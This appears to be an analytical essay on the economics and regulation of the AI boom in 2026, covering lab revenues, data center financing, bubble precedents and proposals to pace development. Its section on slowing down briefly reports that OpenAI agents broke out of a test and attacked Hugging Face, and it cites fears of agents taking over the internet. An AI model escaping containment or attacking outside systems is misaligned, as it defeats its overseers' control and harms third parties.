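Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). It made its first operating profit in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. By the end of October its annualized revenue had reached $81 billion.

OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and its operating loss at $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. According to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), the company expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027 but still expects to use up $40 billion in cash that year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through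 November* (2026), however, reports that revenue had not grown for two months and was running nearly 20 percent below the company's projections for the quarter.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not directly comparable. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

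Cloud companies do most of the building. The largest American ones are on track for $800 billion of capital investment in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, according to Goldman Sachs figures cited by Phillips. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion for 2026, Alphabet $200 billion, Microsoft $175 billion and Meta $150 billion.

They can pay for most of this out of their existing businesses. LaC News24 also cites a Bank of America estimate that investing $1.163 trillion in 2027 would leave them about $163 billion short of cash. Their operations would therefore cover about $1 trillion, or 86 percent, of the investment.

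Still, their borrowing has grown quickly. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion. Much of that is presumably commitments to pay for future rent and purchases, since six large AI investors had only about $460 billion of direct debt, according to a July estimate by Moody's cited in The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). S&P Global has already cut the credit rating of Oracle, one of the weakest of the six, to one notch above junk.

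### A break-even sum

How much would customers have to spend to justify the investment of 2026? A rough answer needs a few assumptions:

- Three quarters of the $800 billion, or $600 billion, is for AI.
- Chips and servers take 60 percent of that, and the rest goes on buildings and power equipment that last 20 years.
- Investors want a return of 10 percent a year.
- Half of what customers pay is left for the hardware and buildings, after electricity, staff and everything else.

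Recovering $1 over n years at a cost of capital r takes a yearly payment of

r / [1 − (1 + r)^(−n)]

which is the formula for a mortgage. At 10 percent it comes to 26 cents for a chip that lasts five years and 12 cents for a building that lasts 20. The next table shows the totals, with a less favorable margin in the last column.

| Chip lifetime | Yearly cost of the 2026 investment | Customer spending needed if half is left | Customer spending needed if 30 percent is left |
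|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $173 billion | $346 billion | $577 billion |
| 5 years | $123 billion | $246 billion | $411 billion |
| 7 years | $102 billion | $204 billion | $340 billion |

How long the chips last matters more than interest rates. If they last five years, cutting the cost of capital from 10 percent to 6 percent lowers the spending needed from $246 billion to $213 billion. If they wear out or become obsolete after three years, the spending needed rises to $346 billion.

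The margin is the hardest number to choose. Anthropic spent $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). That spending was nearly 60 percent of Anthropic's revenue, but some of it covered the cloud companies' electricity and staff.

OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualized revenue of about $131 billion, a little over half of the $246 billion in the middle row. That total leaves out other AI companies' sales and what Google and Meta earn from using AI in search and advertising. But today's revenue also has to pay for chips from earlier years. Payments within the industry don't add any money, because when Anthropic pays Amazon for compute, it is passing on its customers' money.

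On the same assumptions, the investment forecast for 2027 would require another $340 billion a year in customer spending. Covering both years' investment would then take about $585 billion a year, 4.5 times what OpenAI and Anthropic now earn. To reach that in two years, revenue would have to grow about 2.1-fold a year. This is possible, since Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in the past year and OpenAI's nearly tripled, but two or three years without growth would leave revenue far short of the amount needed.

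### What reaches the wider economy

Customers will spend that much only if AI is worth it to them. Economic statistics mostly reflect the construction boom and don't yet show much benefit to customers.

GDP includes investment but subtracts imports, because it measures what a country produces. If an American company buys $100 million of servers and $80 million of that goes to foreign suppliers, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $80 million, and GDP rises by $20 million.

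Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to American growth in the third quarter of 2026 as imports of computers and chips took away. The calculation leaves out data center buildings and power stations, which employ American workers, so AI investment's full contribution to growth was probably positive.

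Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports an estimate that imports of AI equipment took 1.5 percentage points off US GDP growth in the third quarter, which was still 4.3 percent at an annual rate. The GDP calculation subtracts these imports but also counts the same machines as investment, which the newspaper overlooks when it concludes that AI is holding the economy back. It also cites an Oxford Economics forecast from early 2026 that AI investment would add 0.4 percentage points to growth, which seems a more reasonable guide to the size of the effect.

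The boom also has opposing indirect effects. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that gains on AI shares led their owners to spend more, but he also thinks AI is taking resources from other investment. Builders in some regions can't find workers, and construction of business premises other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025.

Investment adds to growth only while it is increasing. If the cloud companies spent $800 billion again in 2027, AI investment would add nothing to that year's growth, and if they spent $600 billion, it would reduce growth. A lasting effect has to come from how businesses use AI.

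The best evidence on that is the survey mentioned earlier, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which covers nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, according to People Matters. Nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment over three years. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week.

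They expected productivity to rise by 1.4 percent over the next three years, output to rise by 0.8 percent, and employment to fall by 0.7 percent. The productivity gain comes to a little under half a percentage point a year, which is within the OECD's range for AI and far below explosive growth.

The survey is somewhat out of date. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, before most of the growth in agents' use. They were asked about a three-year period, so the last few months count for little in their answers. They may also not notice a gain of 1 percent. But the results suggest that AI companies' customers had not yet seen savings large enough to support several hundred billion dollars of yearly spending. A second survey, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), also found little evidence of near-term job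 losses overall, but it found routine clerical work declining and demand for skilled technical staff rising.

### How cheap tokens could break the financing

Falling prices are supposed to drive the loop, but they can also leave a data center company unable to make its fixed monthly loan payments. Suppose a company earns $10 million a month from its chips and pays $7 million for its loans and electricity. If token prices fall by 60 percent and better software raises each chip's output by only 50 percent, its monthly income falls to $6 million, which doesn't cover those payments.

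The companies most exposed to this are "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave, which borrow to build data centers and rent them to AI companies. Roytburg reports that Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion of their bonds vulnerable if token prices fall, because some neoclouds borrowed before signing any tenants. So far, higher chip rents in 2026 have protected them.

AI companies face a different danger because they have committed to renting compute for years ahead. Anthropic's commitments run until 2045 and total $895.4 billion, about 11 times its annualized revenue. Its customers have committed to far less. Ara Kharazian of Ramp told Phillips that a new model can lead businesses to move billions of dollars in spending from one provider to another within a month, so a company could fail to meet its commitments even in a growing market.

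By the fall of 2026, token prices had roughly halved, and spending by the businesses in Ramp's data had stopped growing. When customers get twice as many tokens for the same money, the seller's costs rise unless each token costs half as much to produce.

The AI companies' own figures are more encouraging. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues each rose by nearly half in the third quarter, and Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by another $10 billion in October. Ramp covers only American businesses that use its services, so the growth may have come from other customers or occurred in July. The evidence does not show that total spending has stopped growing, although OpenAI's two flat months are a warning. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, would like to charge business customers for completed work instead of tokens. Revenue would then no longer be tied to the token price, but rivals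 could still charge less for the same work.

### Suppliers that fund their customers

In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer, who uses it to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although no money has come in from outside. If the chips cost $4 billion to make, the chipmaker has in effect exchanged them for $10 billion of shares.

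Investing in an AI company that buys its chips can be sensible for a chipmaker if the AI company has paying customers of its own. If it doesn't, the chipmaker loses its investment and a large customer at the same time. Other investors may also take the chip sales as proof of demand and build more factories and data centers. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that this kind of circular financing hides how much demand there really is.

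Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 was partly circular, because companies that supply AI firms with chips, memory or computing were among the investors. Anthropic and its founders sold $81.3 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering ever. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* reports that suppliers buying shares in a $26 billion private placement included Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft, Micron and TSMC. But $26 billion would pay for less than eight months of Anthropic's compute at the third-quarter rate, and more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. Most of its revenue therefore seems to come from real demand.

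The Bank of England is more worried about how the risks spread. Its report of November 2026 describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). In a common arrangement, a separate company borrows money, builds a data center and leases it to a cloud company. The debt doesn't appear in the cloud company's accounts, but the cloud company has promised to pay the rent and may have guaranteed part of the loan. Nvidia has also agreed to guarantee some other companies' obligations. If AI revenue is lower than expected, several companies could have to pay on such promises at once, and outsiders can't easily work out which ones.

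AI borrowing may also be getting large enough to limit itself. In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for others to borrow. By November, the Bank thought AI borrowing might be helping to push up interest rates worldwide. This is another balancing loop, because higher rates raise the revenue each new data center needs to earn.

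Money was not running out in late 2026, however. In a week when technology shares were falling, investors ordered nearly seven times as many Anthropic shares as were on offer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

### Railways and optical fiber

Two earlier investment booms ended badly for investors and well for users.

In the 1840s British investors rushed to buy shares in new railways. Britain had about 2,400 miles of line in 1845, and Parliament approved over 4,500 more in 1846. Railway investment reached about 7 percent of GDP in 1847. Share prices had started to fall in 1845, two years before construction peaked. Investors had paid only a small deposit for their shares, and the companies could call for the rest as building went on, so investors had to keep paying even after they lost confidence in the lines. By 1850 share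 prices had fallen by about two thirds. Companies abandoned many of the approved lines, but the network still grew to more than 6,000 miles, and passenger journeys roughly doubled between 1845 and 1850.

The American telecom boom of the late 1990s was smaller, with investment peaking at a little over 1 percent of GDP in 2000. Telecom companies laid enormous amounts of optical fiber, and many people believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing almost 13-fold a year. It was actually doubling about once a year. Demand was growing very fast, but not fast enough for the companies to repay their debt.

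Circular financing made the crash worse. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to telecom companies to buy their equipment, and when those customers went bankrupt, the makers lost the loans and future orders. Telecom shares lost roughly $2 trillion, and WorldCom's 2002 bankruptcy was then the largest in American history. Most of the fiber lay unused for years. Buyers bought networks for a small fraction of their original cost, and the cheap capacity later helped make online video practical.

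Roytburg puts AI investment at roughly 2 percent of American GDP a year, which is more than telecom investment at its peak but much less than railway investment. The largest AI investors are also financially stronger than the telecom and railway companies were, because their other businesses are very profitable. However, long-term compute commitments resemble the railway investors' unpaid shares, because payments still come due after investors lose confidence.

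### Would a crash end the loop?

Owners of railway tracks and optical fiber could wait much longer for demand to catch up than owners of AI chips can. Tracks and fiber last for decades, and new equipment at each end of a fiber can multiply how much data it carries.

The world's stock of chips is very young, which would soften the effect at first. If the computing power sold had been growing 2.5-fold each year, every chip lasted exactly five years, and sales then stopped completely, about 85 percent of the computing power would remain after three years, 61 percent after four, and none after five. A crash would therefore leave a few years of cheap compute. The real decline would be more gradual, since companies would keep buying some chips, and six-year-old A100s still had customers in 2026. Buildings, grid connections, new algorithms and trained models would last much longer.

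A crash would disrupt the inner loop of AI research more than ordinary use of AI. If investors stopped funding AI companies, Anthropic could cover most of its present costs from revenue, but OpenAI would have to cut its costs by about half. Both would presumably protect the computing that serves paying customers and spend less on training and experiments. Lower chip rental prices would offset part of these cuts. The cloud companies could keep investing from their profits, but they probably wouldn't want to after a collapse in expected revenue.

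AI research has been through long periods of scarce funding, known as AI winters. *Toward a new AI winter* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how another could happen. In the model, demand attracts investment, investment creates supply, and supply uses up demand, much as a growing population of foxes eats the rabbits it depends on. If investment responds too strongly, the market swings between boom and bust, with demand growing back after each bust. We can't use the model to judge whether investment in AI is too high, because it is theoretical and its clearest match with data is for the digital collectibles market.

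A crash seems more likely to delay the loop than to end it, provided AI stays useful enough that people keep paying for it. But if shrinking budgets held up new data centers and large experiments for five years, forecasts of explosive growth by a particular date would be wrong, even if the loop later resumed at full strength. The loop would end only if investors had been wrong about the technology itself, and even much cheaper AI earned too little to replace the chips.

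## Could regulation or public opposition stop it?

Governments and voters can affect almost every part of the feedback loop. Some rules only slow the loop. Others limit something it needs, such as the electricity a data center may use, or shift work to another place or method.

### Training and releasing models

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a sudden US government order barring foreign nationals from using them (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30, 18 days after imposing it (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). OpenAI also limited its first release of GPT-5.6 under government pressure. These delays slowed the feedback loop by a few weeks at most, and Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half in the next quarter.

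Federal oversight is otherwise mostly voluntary. An executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release but doesn't require them to get a license, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Companies that signed a White House accord in September agreed to let outsiders check their safety controls (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). They must hire an auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

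By December 4, members of Congress had proposed three stronger bills, but none had passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Main requirements | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations |
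| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal safety standards, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

The SAFE AI Act would most affect the loop inside AI companies. A company waiting for permission to release a model loses revenue, but it can still use the model for its own research. The bill would also require tests before internal use, and Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, it would grow about fivefold in that time.

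States could go further, because none of the December proposals overrides stronger state laws. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, an earlier draft of the federal package would have, for three years, overridden state laws on how companies build AI models.

The European Union already has a binding law, the AI Act. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. If training takes more than 10^25 operations, the developer must also assess and reduce serious risks. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine violators up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. These duties slow the loop a little but don't cap it, because a company that meets them can train a model of any size. Stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due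 in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in late 2025 to delay them until December 2027.

### Votes against data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives a slightly different count of 44 restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 percent of voters rejected data center development, and that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures.

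Most of these limits are narrower than a ban. Many apply only to projects above 25 megawatts, or pause approvals for 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have permission. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts at least six places that voted for outright bans. It also describes a Kansas measure that bars, for ten years, data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

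Local opposition has had a modest effect on total construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts that companies expect to open by 2027. The effect is larger in a broader count by Data Center Watch, cited in Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). It found that opposition of all kinds blocked eight projects and delayed nine between March and June 2025, worth $98 billion in total.

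The votes mainly change where AI companies build data centers, rather than stopping the feedback loop. OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware. It takes 40 sites of 25 megawatts to match a one-gigawatt campus. Small sites can serve customers well enough, but they are less suited to training a large model because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Owners of existing data centers may also be able to charge higher rents, which would make AI more expensive.

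Statewide bans would be harder to avoid. Texas has been one of the main places to build, and its governor-elect has called for an immediate moratorium.

### Licensed work, data and payments

American states generally let only licensed professionals prescribe drugs. If a doctor has to approve every prescription that an AI system writes, doctors' time limits how many it can issue. A state could instead have doctors approve every prescription at first, later review them only after the patient has received them, and eventually check just a sample. That would slow the system at the start, then let it expand if it worked well.

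Permanent limits on licensed work could greatly restrict growth. About a fifth of American workers hold a government license for their job. If all that work stayed at its present level and everything else became unlimited, output could reach at most five times its current level, according to the earlier bottleneck formula with σ = 0.5. The true cap would be higher, because the law usually lets doctors and lawyers use AI to get more done as long as they take responsibility for the result.

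Copyright law has mostly changed which data AI companies use. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. The company agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about eight days of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a much stricter reading of the law could stop companies from making money from AI at all.

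AI agents already have considerable freedom to make contracts. Most American states have adopted a 1999 model law that lets software make binding agreements without human review. Payments are more restricted. European rules usually require a customer to confirm an online payment in two ways, such as with a password and a phone, though small purchases can be exempt. This slows an agent that makes many purchases, because its owner has to keep confirming them. In the United States, two members of Congress have proposed guidelines for tracking agents and verifying who built them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

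### What happened to nuclear power

In the 1960s many people expected nuclear reactors to supply most of the world's electricity. Countries with access to much the same technology then made very different choices.

| Country | Policy | Nuclear share of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| France | Large state building program from 1974 | About 8% in 1974, 75% in 1990 |
| United States | Stricter safety rules, more than 100 canceled orders | About 20% since 1990 |
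| South Korea | Repeated construction of similar designs | About 30% now |
| Germany | Gradual shutdown under laws of 2002 and 2011 | About 30% in 2000, none since 2023 |
| Italy | Shutdown after a 1987 referendum | Under 5% in 1986, none since 1990 |

Regulation was only part of the reason utilities in the United States canceled nuclear reactors. Electricity demand slowed in the 1970s while interest rates rose, so some utilities would have canceled reactors anyway. But rules also affected costs. The energy researcher Jessica Lovering and colleagues found in 2016 that reactor construction costs had risen steeply in the United States and fallen in South Korea.

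The world's reactors produced about as much electricity in 2024 as in 2006, even though China was building them quickly. Enough countries closed reactors or stopped building them to offset the growth elsewhere, without an international treaty requiring it.

Local opposition can limit construction even when building would be very profitable. San Francisco has restricted new homes for about half a century despite high housing prices. Existing residents can vote against a new building, but the people who would live in it often can't vote there. Data centers produce a similar conflict, but they can serve customers from another state, so one city's refusal does less to limit how much capacity is built overall.

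People who lose work could also demand limits. After a strike in 2024, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won a contract that bars fully automated ports until 2030. In early industrial Britain, most workers could not vote, and the government sent soldiers to protect the new machines. If AI displaced millions of voters within a few years, politicians would have much more reason to take the workers' side, though they might offer money instead of restrictions.

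### Would a worldwide block last?

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could delay AI's effect on growth but is unlikely to hold off explosive growth for decades. They argue that countries would give up too much by refusing AI that could do most jobs. If one country grew by 2 percent a year and a rival by 30 percent, the rival's economy would grow 11-fold relative to the first country's within ten years. The rival could also gain a military advantage.

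A block would also have to cover every large economy to work. Suppose the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, grew by 40 percent a year while every other country grew by 3 percent. World growth would pass 30 percent after about seven years.

Limits on training also get harder to enforce as algorithms improve. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu thought governments could enforce restrictions on training runs above about 10^27 operations for some time. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than a tenth of that to train. A government could lower the limit every year, but it would eventually have to monitor much smaller computers. The human brain runs on very little energy, so in principle the limit on training human-level AI might have to fall extremely far.

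The historical example is less convincing. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to stop skilled workers and textile machines from leaving the country, but smugglers got them out anyway. England was trying to keep a valuable technology to itself while other countries wanted it, so its failure is little evidence about whether countries would choose to do without a technology they feared.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI rules to resemble the imperfect control of nuclear arms more than the regulation of nuclear power. A country that rejects reactors can burn coal or gas instead, but one that rejects AI would have no comparable substitute for a workforce it could copy. This is a strong reason to doubt that a block would last once another country was growing explosively, but a weaker one before then, because governments would be giving up gains that they, like most of the executives surveyed,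 had not yet seen. Differing national restrictions could therefore hold AI back for years before competition became strong enough to undo them.

Institutions can also limit growth without banning anything. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that migrants from poor countries close more than 40 percent of the wage gap with Americans as soon as they move, and attributes this to better technology and institutions. Countries with the same AI models could likewise grow at very different rates, depending on how easily companies can build, hire and reorganize.

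### The case for slowing down deliberately

Some people who expect great benefits from AI want to slow it down for safety. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that protection against the risks can keep up. The risks he names are loss of control over AI, its use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption.

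In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) quotes Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's fear that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like this could take over the entire internet. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. In 2023 he saw little point in slowing down, because models were too weak to reveal much about these risks.

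OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards (Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help pace automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given capability level are developed.

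If one company stopped alone, that would mostly change who leads. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks a credible slowdown requires leading labs in several countries to stop on the same terms and verify that the others have stopped. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Amodei's plan starts with independent evaluators inside AI companies, then moves to coordination among democracies and eventually with China.

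Both governments reacted badly to the proposal. President Trump said regulation could bankrupt the industry and called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax. Alberto quotes China's Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. These reactions support Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about competition. But security fears can also lead a government to restrict its own companies, as the June order against Anthropic's models shows.

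The companies' motives are mixed too, though we can't tell from that whether the risks are real. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing toward superintelligence, which encourages others to race. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that the compulsory testing OpenAI supports would favor large, well-funded companies over cheaper Chinese competitors.

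Amodei wants a delay, and still expects AI to speed up economic growth greatly. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, WLRN reports. Their definition includes systems able to match human cognitive performance, so the ban would rule out much of the AI that models of explosive growth assume.

### Rules that could speed adoption

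Clear rules can also make people more willing to use AI. Suppose an agent would save a clinic $50,000 a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of making an error that costs $10 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so the clinic should not use it. If compulsory testing cut the chance to 0.1 percent, the expected loss would fall to $10,000 and the agent would be worth using. Making the developer liable would give it a reason to prevent errors, though it would add the remaining expected loss to its price.

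Nuclear power is again a precedent. In 1957 Congress limited companies' liability for reactor accidents because private insurers would not cover the full risk, and a decade later utilities were ordering dozens of reactors. But when safety rules kept changing during construction, builders had to redo finished work and costs rose. An AI developer could likewise plan for a demanding safety test it knew about before training began, but requirements that changed halfway through would be much harder to handle.
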